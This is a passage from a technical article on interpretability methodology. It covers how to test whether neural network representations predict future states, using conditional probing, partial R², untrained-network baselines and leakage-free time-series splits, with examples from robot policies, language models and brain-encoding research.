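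Noise in the measured present causes a subtler failure. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues warn in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* that adjusting for a baseline value can make a variable appear to affect change when no true change took place. Suppose that temperatures across rooms have a variance of 1, that no room ever changes, and that the thermometer adds noise with a variance of 0.25. The best forecast of the next reading is 0.8 times the present one, because extreme readings tend to be partly noise. Subtracting this forecast leaves a fifth of the true temperature in the residual. A representation that encodes the true temperature therefore predicts the residual with an R² of 0.09, and one that encodes both the true temperature and the present reading reaches 0.44. This counts as predictive information relative to the measured state under the formal definition, but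 it shows only that the representation encodes the present temperature more accurately than the thermometer measures it. Experiments with speech show that residualising can also fail to remove such dependencies in real data.

The residual score can also be too low. If the network stores information about the future only in a sum with the present state, a linear probe can't separate the two. Conditional probing solves this by giving the probe the present state as a second input.

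R² also measures only how well a probe predicts the average outcome. A representation might contain information that the next few seconds will be turbulent but not about the direction of change, and R² on any of the three targets would not detect it. *Memory-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (2026) covers this case by including the squares of future increments among its targets, at horizons of one to six steps, after removing from each what the current signal linearly predicts.

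### One example through all three targets

In the process from the previous section, each value is 0.98 times the last one plus fresh noise, called the innovation. For the state to have a variance of 1, the innovation must have a variance of $1 - 0.98^2 = 0.0396$. Suppose the representation contains the exact present state and a signal that accounts for half the variance of the next innovation. In a robot, this signal might be the planned action. The other half of the variance, 0.0198, remains unexplained and is the mean squared error of the best linear probe on every target.

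| Target, one step ahead | Variance of the target | R² from the present state alone | R² from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Change | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Residual | 0.0396 | 0 | 0.5 |

The representation and its probe errors are the same in each row. The improvement of 0.02 looks negligible on the raw target, but on the residual target the probe explains half of the remaining variance. The Gaussian formula gives half a bit of predictive information.

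Here the change target is nearly as good as the residual target, because regression to the mean contributes only 0.01. The change target also needs no fitted forecast, so it is more convenient for slow, smooth states. But an experimenter has to measure the contribution to know that it is small, and could then just as well subtract it.

A representation needs different information to score well on each target. If it contained the signal about the innovation but not the present state, the change score would fall only from 0.505 to 0.495, while the raw score would fall to 0.02. If it contained only the sum of the present state and the signal, as a single number, the residual score would fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

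### Noise and the choice of horizon

Subtracting one measurement from another increases the share of noise in the target, because the change contains the noise of both measurements but only a small part of the signal. Suppose a sensor adds noise with a variance of 0.02 to the state in the example. Noise then makes up only 2% of the raw target's variance. The true change over one step has a variance of 0.04, and the noise in the two readings adds another 0.04, so noise makes up half of the variance of the measured change.

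Part of this noise is predictable. If the target is computed from the same camera frame that the network receives, the representation may encode the noise in that frame. A probe can then predict that this noise will be gone in the later frame, and in this example that prediction would explain a quarter of the variance of the measured change. Subtracting an average of several recent frames reduces the problem. *Gaze World Model* (2026), which forecasts the features of future video, found that repeating the last observed features gave a larger error than repeating their average over the observed frames, and attributed the difference to noise.

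A longer horizon reduces the effect of sensor noise, because the true change grows while the noise stays the same. With the same sensor, the true change makes up 50% of the measured variance at one step, 90% at ten steps and 96% at thirty. However, a longer horizon also includes more innovations, which the network may have no information about. The next table shows results for the same representation at longer horizons, without sensor noise. The representation still has information about only the first innovation.

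| Horizon K | Change R², present state alone | Change R², representation | Residual R², representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

From ten steps onwards, the change score rises while the predictive information disappears. Regression to the mean produces the entire rise, because the present state predicts more of the change as $\rho$ falls. A graph of the change score against the horizon could therefore make the network look best at predicting the distant future.

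In the robot policy that Molinari and colleagues studied, the R² of the best probes for the change rose from between 0.09 and 0.18 at one step to between 0.52 and 0.67 at thirty, depending on the set of tasks, then fell beyond about 100 steps. They attribute the rise to noise, which they found to dominate at one step using Allan variance, a method from sensor testing that measures fluctuations over different time spans. That is plausible, but regression to the mean would also produce a rising curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

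Forecasts that build on their own earlier output can also accumulate errors. *DeltaWAM* (2026) describes a robot model whose predicted image features had a lower error than a copy of the current frame at every horizon shown. Its errors still accumulated, and a policy trained with six predicted steps performed better than one trained with eight, the full length of the action sequence.

At a reasonable horizon, the true change clearly exceeds the noise and the actions under way still influence the outcome. No single horizon suits every coordinate, so the experimenter should report several, each with the score from the present state.

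### Restricting the target to what changes

An experimenter can also score only the parts of the state that move or are relevant to the task. *AdaPolicy* probes for the future position of the object the robot is handling. *Gaze World Model* reports its error separately for the 20% of image patches with the most motion. Its forecasts reduced the error by 3.5% over all patches and by 5.8% over those high-motion patches, compared with repeating the average of the observed features.

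Selecting patches by how much they will move uses knowledge of the future. The score then measures only how well the network predicts the movement of patches that do move, and constantly predicting motion in static patches does not lower it. Selecting patches by their present state, such as all those within the gripper's reach, avoids this problem. Reporting scores for static patches alongside those for moving patches at least reveals false predictions of motion.

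Some changes are events rather than quantities, such as a gripper closing on a cup. Whether the robot will be holding the cup in 20 steps is a raw target, and persistence predicts it well. To turn it into a change target, the experimenter keeps only the time steps at which the robot isn't holding the cup and has the probe predict whether it will grasp the cup within the next 20. If this happens after 2% of those steps, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. A better one is the probability that the probe ranks a random step that is followed by a grasp within 20 steps above a random step that isn't, which is 0.5 for guessing. The present state is still a strong baseline, because the distance between the gripper and the cup may predict the grasp.

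## Baselines: the input, the untrained network and the probe itself

A network computes its activations from its input, so it seems that a probe on the activations could never predict the future better than the input itself allows. Information theory confirms this. Let $x_{\le t}$ be everything the network has received up to time $t$, including any random numbers it drew along the way. The data processing inequality then states that

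$$I(h_t; s_{t+K}) \le I(x_{\le t}; s_{t+K}),$$

because processing can lose information but never add any. An experimenter who counted the whole input history as the present state would find zero predictive information in every network, however well it forecasts.

Yet probes on representations often beat probes on the input. In the Breakout simulators from the first section, a linear probe predicted the ball's position from the activations with an R² of up to 0.85, but did worse than a constant guess when predicting it from the pixels.

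### Usable information

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could find out. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encrypted document. The document has as much mutual information with its topic as the decrypted version, because mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to decrypt it. A linear probe can't decrypt the document, so it can only use the decrypted version.

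They measure what a probe can use with V-information, a quantity that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The experimenter first picks a class of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones. Each probe $f$ in the class takes a value of the input $R$ and outputs a probability distribution over the target $Y$. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best probe in the class:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E[-\log f[R](Y)]$$

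The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with a probe that receives no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the usable information is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies. The inequality no longer applies when $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, because a network can then increase the usable information by doing computations that the probe cannot.

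For a numerical target, R² can be converted into usable information. If each linear probe outputs a normal distribution centred on its prediction, with a variance fitted to the data, the log loss of the best probe depends only on its mean squared error. The usable information is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2)$ bits, whether or not the data are Gaussian. The formula for predictive information in the first section required Gaussian data, but it holds without that condition if it refers only to information that linear probes can use. A finite sample still gives only an estimate.

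In an extreme case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the five numbers that describe the state of CartPole through an invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. A probe with two hidden layers still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but a linear probe did poorly. Nonlinear mixing can also make information harder for a network to use. They could solve the task with LeWM, one of the world models they trained, when its input was the raw state or the state after one layer of mixing, but not after two or three layers.

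When a representation beats the input, the network has computed something useful, but not necessarily a forecast. A linear probe can't find the ball in the pixels of Breakout. If a network locates the ball, a probe on its representation will therefore predict the ball's position a moment later better than a probe on the pixels, even if the network represents only the ball's present position. To avoid counting this as forecasting, the experimenter should use the measured present state, including the ball's coordinates, as the baseline.

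### Separate scores and joint scores

Hewitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a baseline. Baselined probing trains one probe on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracts the scores. With the present state as the baseline, this is

$$\text{Perf}(h_t) - \text{Perf}(s_t),$$

where Perf is the held-out performance. Conditional probing gives the present state to both probes:

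$$\text{Perf}([s_t; h_t]) - \text{Perf}([s_t; 0])$$

The semicolon means that the probe receives both vectors as one long input. The zero fills the place of the missing representation, and training a probe on $s_t$ alone works just as well. If Perf is the negative log loss, conditional probing estimates the conditional usable information,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_t \to s_{t+K} \mid s_t) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(s_{t+K} \mid s_t) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(s_{t+K} \mid s_t, h_t),$$

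which is the usable counterpart of predictive information.

Baselined and conditional probing can give different results for the same representation. For example, a room's temperature in an hour might be its present temperature plus the warming from a heater that a network has just set, where the two parts are independent and have equal variance. A probe on the present temperature alone predicts the future temperature with an R² of 0.5. If the representation contains only the heater setting, a probe on it also has an R² of 0.5, so baselined probing shows no gain. A probe on both inputs has an R² of 1, so conditional probing shows a gain of 0.5. If the representation contained only a copy of the present temperature, both methods would show no gain.

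Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ELMo, a language network with one layer that represents each word without its context and two layers that add context. They trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, using the context-free layer as the baseline. Baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers therefore came from the loss of information that the baseline already provided. In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, information about parts of speech also seemed to fade in the later layers under baselined probing, but conditional probing showed that the information not available from the word alone persists much deeper. Conditioning did not change the trend for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

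A robot policy could show the same pattern if its later layers discard details of the present scene but keep the plan. Its baselined score would then fall with depth even if the later layers contained as much predictive information as the earlier ones.

With unlimited data, the conditional score could not be lower than the baselined one, because a probe with both inputs can always ignore the baseline. In ELMo's first contextual layer, however, the conditional score for sentiment is 0.17 bits and the baselined score is 0.18, presumably because of estimation error. The problem can be worse for a representation with thousands of coordinates, because the probe can overfit so much that the conditional score is negative. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces the overfitting. But if the penalty is the same for all inputs, it also shrinks the weights on the present state, so the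 joint probe may use the present state less well than the baseline probe. Using separate penalties for the two inputs avoids this.

### Partial R²

If the present state already has an R² of 0.96, conditional probing can add at most 0.04. Partial R² expresses the gain as a share of this remaining room:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{R^2_{s,h} - R^2_s}{1 - R^2_s} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{s,h}}{\text{MSE}_s}$$

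The subscript $s$ refers to the probe on the present state and $s,h$ to the probe with both inputs. The partial R² is a skill score whose reference forecast is the best probe on the present state. An increase in R² from 0.96 to 0.98 gives a partial R² of 0.5.

Partial R² also has the advantage of being the same for raw, change and residual targets. Clifton and Clifton showed that switching from the raw target to the change only lowers the weight on the present state by one. The target and the prediction therefore both fall by $s_t$, and the error stays the same on every sample. The same argument covers the residual target if the forecast $g$ is linear, because the probe can absorb $g$ into its weights on the present state. Ordinary R² differs between the targets only because its denominator is the target's variance.

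The next table again uses the process in which each value is 0.98 times the previous value plus an innovation. A signal accounts for half the innovation's variance, and four representations contain different combinations of this signal and the present state. The first three columns of scores are for a probe that receives only the representation.

| What the representation contains | Raw R² | Change R² | Residual R² | Partial R², with the present state as a second input |
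|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state only | 0.960 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Present state and signal, separately | 0.980 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Signal only | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Only the sum of the present state and the signal | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

The probe detects the signal in all three representations that contain it when it also receives the present state as input. Without the present state, for each target, there is one representation in which the probe barely detects the signal.

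The equivalence is exact only for ordinary least squares. A ridge penalty pulls the weight on the present state towards zero. With a weight of zero, the probe predicts the long-run mean if the target is the raw value, and persistence if the target is the change. The choice of target can still affect the result with a ridge penalty or when the probe is a shallow network.

The last row also shows why an experimenter who residualises the target should residualise the representation too. Nearly all the variance of the sum comes from the present state, which does not help predict the residual. If the probe puts enough weight on the sum to use the signal, it also adds a large error from the present state. The experimenter can fix this by predicting each coordinate of $h_t$ from $s_t with a linear regression fitted on the training episodes, and subtracting the prediction. This leaves only the signal,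 and the residual R² rises from 0.01 to 0.5. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, least squares on the two sets of residuals leaves the same errors as the joint regression.

For a representation with a single coordinate, the cost of leaving out this step has a simple formula:

$$R^2_{\text{target residualised only}} = R^2_{\text{partial}} \times (1 - R^2_{h \mid s}),$$

where $R^2_{h \mid s}$ is the share of the representation's variance that the present state explains. In the example this share is 98%, so almost nothing of the 0.5 is left. With linear probes and enough data, residualising only the target can hide predictive information but cannot create it.

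### What the baseline should contain

Besides the present state, the baseline should include anything else the experimenter does not want to count as prediction. It should include elapsed time, because episodes often follow a schedule. If a robot usually reaches the bin after about 100 steps, elapsed time alone is enough to predict roughly where its arm will be. It should also include task identity, because different tasks end in different places. A linear probe that receives time and task as separate inputs can't represent a different path for each task, so a better input is the average state at time $t+K$ over the training episodes of the same task.

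For an agent, the baseline should also contain the chosen action, because a policy's activations normally encode it. If the representation still improves the forecast when the baseline includes the action, it may encode plans for later actions, parts of the state that the baseline lacks, or the result of a computation that the probe can't do, such as whether a push will tip over a cup. Of these, the computed result is the closest to an internal model of physics.

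The baseline should include only actions that the policy has already chosen by time $t$. An action that the robot takes five steps later depends on what happened in the meantime, so including it would leak future information into the baseline.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, controlled for some of these factors. They studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They trained linear probes to predict a score that stays at 0 throughout a failed episode and rises towards 1 as a successful episode nears its end. The data were 311,719 frames from 1,400 episodes in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks. For networks with several layers, the table shows the result from the best layer.

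| Input to the linear probe | R², new episodes of known tasks | R², unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2, an image network | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| The robot's measurements of its own body | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Share of the episode that has passed | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Task identity | −0.001 | −0.002 |

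The last two baselines look very weak, but Zhang and colleagues gave the probe only one of them at a time, and even with both, a linear probe can't combine them into a separate schedule for each task. The random projection, which involves no training, scores much higher, at nearly three quarters of OpenVLA's score on known tasks. DINOv2, which was trained without robot actions, comes closer still. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to a robot policy.

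To control for time and task together, they compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step whose true scores differed by at least 0.20. The probe is right about a pair if it predicts a higher score for the frame with the higher true score. Their main probe, on Pi0.5, was right for 94.2% of 4,605 pairs from three tasks. Over ten runs, with two choices of layer and five random seeds each, the average was 92.2% and the lowest was 89.6%. This is good evidence that the probe's predictions depend on more than the time step and the task.

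It is not evidence of predictive information, because the pairs do not match on the present state or the chosen action. At the same time step, one robot may have the plate almost in place while another has pushed it out of reach, and the difference is visible in the image. A test for prediction would need pairs in which the scenes look alike but the outcomes differ.

The study's shuffled control is also of limited use, because it mainly checks the scoring procedure. It randomly chooses which frame of each pair counts as the better one. Accuracy then falls to about 50%, as it would for any probe on such pairs.

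Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to help Pi0.5 choose among 16 candidate action sequences. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate was 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for a random choice among the candidates and 26.7% for the policy's default choice. However, the selector also ran the start of each candidate in the simulator, gave priority to any that succeeded there, and otherwise combined the simulator's reward with the probe's prediction. Isolating the probe's contribution would require a comparison with a selector that uses the simulator without the probe.

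### What the probe can learn by itself

A flexible probe may score well on any representation that distinguishes its inputs, by memorising the answer for each input. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. In a control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the representation.

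Control tasks need inputs that recur, since otherwise the memorised labels are useless on held-out data. Words recur often, but a robot's exact joint angles rarely do, so the experimenter would first have to sort the angles into a limited number of categories.

Voita and Titov suggested another approach in 2020, based on description length. Suppose one person wants to send the labels to another who already has the representations, and may send a probe to help predict them. The description length is the number of bits needed to describe the probe plus the number needed to correct its errors. A complicated probe that has memorised its answers takes many bits to describe, so it saves few overall. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Voita and Titov found that the exact form of the probe mattered less with this method. Description length also reflects how hard a probe is to learn, whereas V-information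 depends only on how well the best probe in a class predicts. Conditional probing works with either measure.

A more direct check is to change the probe and see whether the conclusion changes. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, did this with agents that steer a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them according to fixed rules as it receives symbols. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and earns a reward if the machine ends in one of certain states. Allchin scored probes for the current state by

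$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m},$$

where $m$ is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent state. On 106 of 153 randomly generated automata, linear probes had an average recovery below 0.5. With a hidden layer added to the probe, 103 of the 106 remained below it, so the low scores were mostly not due to the linear probe's limits.

The agent's behaviour can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If an agent keeps the automaton in only a few of its states, the current state is easier to guess. When Allchin ran the trained networks on randomly chosen symbols instead, ten more automata fell below the threshold, while four rose above it. Allchin also trained networks of the same architecture directly on the true states, which reached an accuracy of nearly 1. This gives an upper reference point and rules out the explanation that the agents' networks could not represent the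 state.

Shuffling the training targets checks whether the probe and its training procedure can produce a good score when there is no real relationship between inputs and targets to learn. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train a control probe on the true state with the targets in random order, then score it on held-out episodes with the targets in the correct order. The control probe can learn little more than a typical value, so an error of 100% in their results is roughly that of a constant guess. For two world models that saw only one video frame at a time, the error in reading velocities was about 130%. A probe can do worse than a constant guess because it still fits accidental patterns in its training data. With three frames, the error fell to about 11.5% for one model and 10.2% for the other.

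Beating shuffled targets is a weak test for a probe of future states. Shuffling breaks every link between the representation and the targets, including the one between present and future, so a representation that only copies the present state passes easily.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network of the same architecture is a stricter comparison. Its random weights scramble the input but rarely destroy the information in it, so a probe may still extract a good deal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely make such a comparison when they claim that a network represents something. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict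 the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons* replaces the salmon with BERT, a language network, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also classified the sentences better than chance. The paper says that correcting for the number of tests would remove this artifact, and its appendix discusses effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

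In the appendix, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the trained network and on 100 randomised copies. The p-value is the share of all 101 networks that score at least as high as the trained one, so it can't be lower than 1/101. They applied this test to three tasks.

- **Sentiment:** With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. The gap did widen in the later layers.
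- **Parts of speech:** With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks significantly.
- **Places:** The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. Here the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors with which the network first represents each token. A probe on these embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. After passing through the random layers, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers scored higher than the randomised ones, by about 25 standard deviations of the randomised scores.

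The part-of-speech results arise because each word has its own vector even when the weights are random, and many words are almost always the same part of speech. A linear probe can therefore learn which vectors belong to nouns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words and survives the random layers. The sentiment result probably has a similar cause, because words like "terrible" indicate a sentence's sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since a test can miss a difference when it has too little data.

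The difference of 25 standard deviations in the place-name test is reliable, but it may not be large. Probes on randomised networks all score about the same, so even a small improvement can amount to many standard deviations.

The same test shows that an untrained network can't replace the input as a baseline. Random layers reduced the score from 0.45 to 0.38. A trained layer that scored 0.42 would beat the random layers but still do worse than the input embeddings. An experimenter who compared it only with the random layers would conclude that it had learned geography, when it had made the information harder to read.

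*The Dead Salmons* lists other ways to construct a null network. Randomising only one block of layers tests that block's contribution. A partly trained copy can show whether the result appears only late in training. Randomly rotating the activations is useful for methods that examine individual coordinates, but it can't serve as a control for a least-squares probe because it leaves the probe's predictions unchanged.

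### What each comparison tests

A probe of future states can also score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network predicts nothing, because training may only have made the present state easier to decode. The Othello networks in the first section are an example, since their probes recovered the current board. The table lists what an experimenter can conclude from each comparison if the result is reliable.

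| Comparison | What a better score indicates | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets or a constant guess | The representation is related to the future state | A copy of the present state |
| Control task | The probe does more than memorise | A copy of the present state |
| Probe on the raw input | The network made something easier to extract | Better access to the present state |
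| Untrained network | Training made the target easier to extract | Better access to the present state |
| Present state alone, against present state and representation | The representation adds usable information about the future | The clock, the task or the chosen action |
| The same, with time, task and action in the baseline | The representation adds something beyond these as well | Errors in the measured present, or a relation too complex for the probe to compute from the baseline |

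To support a claim that a network learned to predict, the experimenter can use conditional probing to compute the partial R² for both the trained and the untrained network. If the baseline contains a single frame but the network receives several, even the untrained network may have a positive partial R², because a probe can decode velocities from its activations. Only the amount by which the trained network's partial R² exceeds the untrained network's is due to training.

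## Splitting time-ordered data and estimating uncertainty

All of these comparisons rely on held-out data, so they only work if the probe hasn't effectively seen the test samples during training. A random split of time-ordered data violates this condition. If the experimenter trains on a random 80% of the time steps, 96% of the held-out steps have a training step directly before or after them. Adjacent steps have nearly the same representation and target, so the probe can score well by matching a test step to its neighbour and repeating the neighbour's target. This is a form of leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the probe through the training data.

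Repeating a neighbour's target is a persistence forecast over one step. Its R² is $2r - 1$, where $r$ is the target's autocorrelation from one step to the next. The change target doesn't necessarily help, because changes over long horizons overlap. The 30-step change that starts at step 100 shares 29 of its 30 steps with the change that starts at step 101. In a random walk, where every step is independent of the others, two changes over $K$ steps that start $j$ steps apart have a correlation of

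$$1 - \frac{j}{K} \quad \text{for } j \le K,$$

and zero beyond that. With $K = 30$, neighbouring changes correlate at 0.967, so repeating the neighbour's change gives an R² of 0.93. Nothing can predict the changes of a random walk, yet a probe could reach this score under a random split.

A linear probe on a wide enough representation can predict mainly from the training steps most similar to the new one. Ridge regression outputs a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that depend on how similar the new representation is to each training representation. These weights can concentrate on the few most similar steps when the representation has thousands of coordinates, but not when it has five. Leakage therefore helps a probe on a wide layer more than a probe on a short description of the present state, so under a random split even conditional probing can show a gain that isn't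 real.

### Four ways to split

| Split | What the probe is tested on | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random time steps | Moments between training moments | The probe can fill in gaps in recordings it already knows |
| Contiguous blocks | A new stretch of a known recording | The probe works at other times in the same recording, apart from some leakage at the edges |
| Contiguous blocks with a gap | The same, minus the steps near each edge | The same, with little or no leakage at the edges |
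| Whole episodes | Episodes absent from training | The probe works on new episodes of the same kind |

The gap should be at least $K$ steps long, since the target of the last training step lies $K$ steps later, and long enough for the autocorrelation to fade. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of brain recordings, uses both contiguous designs. For one set of tasks, it puts the training data first, then the validation data (for choosing settings), then the test data, so that the validation data act as a buffer between the other two. For another set, it alternates five-minute blocks of training, validation and test data, with 20-second gaps between blocks.

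Longer blocks reduce leakage but make the test harder, because recordings drift over time and the test data differ more from the training data. A lower score under a stricter split may therefore come from less leakage, more drift, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Splitting by episode is the natural choice for robots and games, but it can still leak information between the training and test sets if two episodes are nearly the same. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) handles the same problem in brain recordings, where several people may hear the same sentence, by putting all recordings of a sentence on the same side of the split. For a simulated robot, the equivalent is to keep all episodes with the same starting state together.

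Leakage can also come from preparation steps. If the experimenter rescales the activations using the mean and variance of the whole data set, the rescaled training data contain a little information about the test data. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) avoids this by fitting every such step, including the ridge penalty and any dimensionality reduction, on the training data only. The forecast $g$ used to compute a residual target also needs to be fitted on the training data only.

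### A feature set that only encodes time

The clearest demonstration of leakage comes from neuroscience, where researchers use a language model's activations to predict brain activity. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. OpenAI's GPT2-XL did best, and on one set accounted for all the variance that wasn't measurement noise. They interpreted this as evidence that the brain is also optimised for predicting the next word.

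*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these recordings. In the main set, people read short passages in a scanner, which took one image after each sentence. One experiment had 96 passages of four sentences, and the other had 72 passages of three or four. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data, so sentences from the same passage were often in both. Some brain activity unrelated to the text persists from one sentence to the next within a passage.

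To measure how much this matters, they built a set of features called OASM, which encodes only closeness in time and nothing about what the sentences mean. Each sentence in the data set gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others. They then spread each 1 over the neighbouring sentences in the same passage with a bell-shaped filter. Sentences in the same passage therefore have similar vectors, and sentences in different passages share no active coordinates.

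The table shows results under shuffled splits. The last column compares GPT2-XL's scores across layers under shuffled and contiguous splits. The contiguous splits held out whole passages, sentences or stories.

| Recordings | Score of OASM | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that OASM also explains | Correlation of layer scores between the two splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, experiment 1 | Higher than GPT2-XL | 81.5% | −0.929 |
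| Passages, experiment 2 | Higher than GPT2-XL | 62.7% | −0.764 |
| Single sentences, read word by word | 91.6% of GPT2-XL's | 56.8% | 0.622 |
| Spoken stories | 103.6 times GPT2-XL's | not given | not given |

For the passages, the choice of split reversed the ranking of the layers. Early and late layers did best under shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best when whole passages were held out. An experimenter using shuffled splits to find the layer most similar to the brain would therefore have picked the wrong one. The single sentences were less affected. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that this is because electrodes on the brain's surface pick up a less autocorrelated signal than a scanner does.

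OASM can't score above zero when whole passages are held out, because a test passage's coordinates are zero throughout training. The same group confirmed this with more models in a later study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), where GPT2-XL's score fell under contiguous splits but remained significantly above OASM's. The reversal of the layers also held for three ways of combining a sentence's token activations, with correlations of −0.60, −0.86 and −0.85. The advantage of GPT-style models over models that read text in both directions did not hold up, but models that use context still beat fixed word vectors, as Schrimpf and colleagues had reported.

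In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase agrees with the criticism of shuffled splits but warns against applying it to the whole field. In a spot check, he found that most of the studies he knew already used contiguous splits or separate test stories. He also considers the three sets of recordings small and unusual, and notes that other groups have found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores in much larger datasets.

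Leakage may not explain all of the drop in scores under stricter splits. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found a brain score of about 0.35 when they split the passages data by sentence and about 0.10 when they split it by passage. One possible reason is that a test sentence's activations also encode earlier sentences from the training data. But the sentence split still gave about 0.26 without this context, so they tentatively ruled it out as the main cause. They could not separate the two remaining explanations, autocorrelation in the brain signal and the difficulty of generalising to new topics, with the existing data. OASM's results suggest that autocorrelation explains much of the drop, since OASM has no access to topics except through the passage itself.

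### Checking a split for leakage

Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared three of the four splits in *LITcoder*, which presents a software library for predicting brain activity from features of language. On two sets of brain scans of people listening to stories, shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones. Trimming the edges of the contiguous blocks lowered the scores further, which suggests that untrimmed blocks still leak a little information between training and test data.

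The library also includes a time-only baseline. Its features come from a matrix in which the similarity between time steps $i$ and $j$ is $\exp(-|i-j|/\ell)$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. The experimenter trains a probe on these features with the same split used for the real probe. A high score means that a probe can do well under that split using only closeness in time.

For data with many episodes, a version that gives each episode its own coordinates, as OASM does, is easier to interpret. Features that encode elapsed time the same way in every episode could score well on new episodes just because robots follow a schedule, and that score wouldn't indicate a fault in the split.

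Leakage doesn't always change the conclusion, but experimenters can only find out by trying a stricter split. *BaRISTA* (2025), a model of recordings from electrodes inside the brain, beat its competitors both when non-overlapping segments were randomly assigned to training and test data and under a stricter chronological split.

### Splits in recent probing studies

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, keep whole episodes together when splitting data to probe the robot policy Pi0. Their results show that a probe can work on held-out episodes and still fail when the scenes change. Probes for the position of the object being handled worked on new episodes of the original scenes. On scenes with changes such as different lighting or camera angles, the same probes had a median R² of −1.32 or −3.33, depending on the part of the network. Performance mostly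 recovered when probes were trained on the changed scenes, so the information was still there but in a different form.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to detect when the robot policy OpenVLA was about to fail because a black rectangle covered part of its view. The probe ranked a step shortly before a failure above an earlier step 97.2% of the time. However, the training and test runs shared tasks, starting states and a random seed, so Mahato and Ren do not claim that the probe can predict failures in independent episodes. When the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered, the figure was 68.9%. The shifted runs also reused the starting states, so this figure doesn't measure performance on independent episodes either.

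*Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (Han and Qu, 2026) uses held-out windows of 200 steps, four from each simulated sequence, and trains a linear probe on a random 80% of them. About 99% of the test windows therefore come from a sequence that also has at least one window in the training set. Han and Qu call the R² values of 0.91 and 0.88 for two training runs optimistic and use the probe only as a safeguard. The inflation may be small, because a linear probe with 128 inputs has little capacity to memorise 6,400 windows, but only a split by sequence could confirm this.

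### The effective sample size

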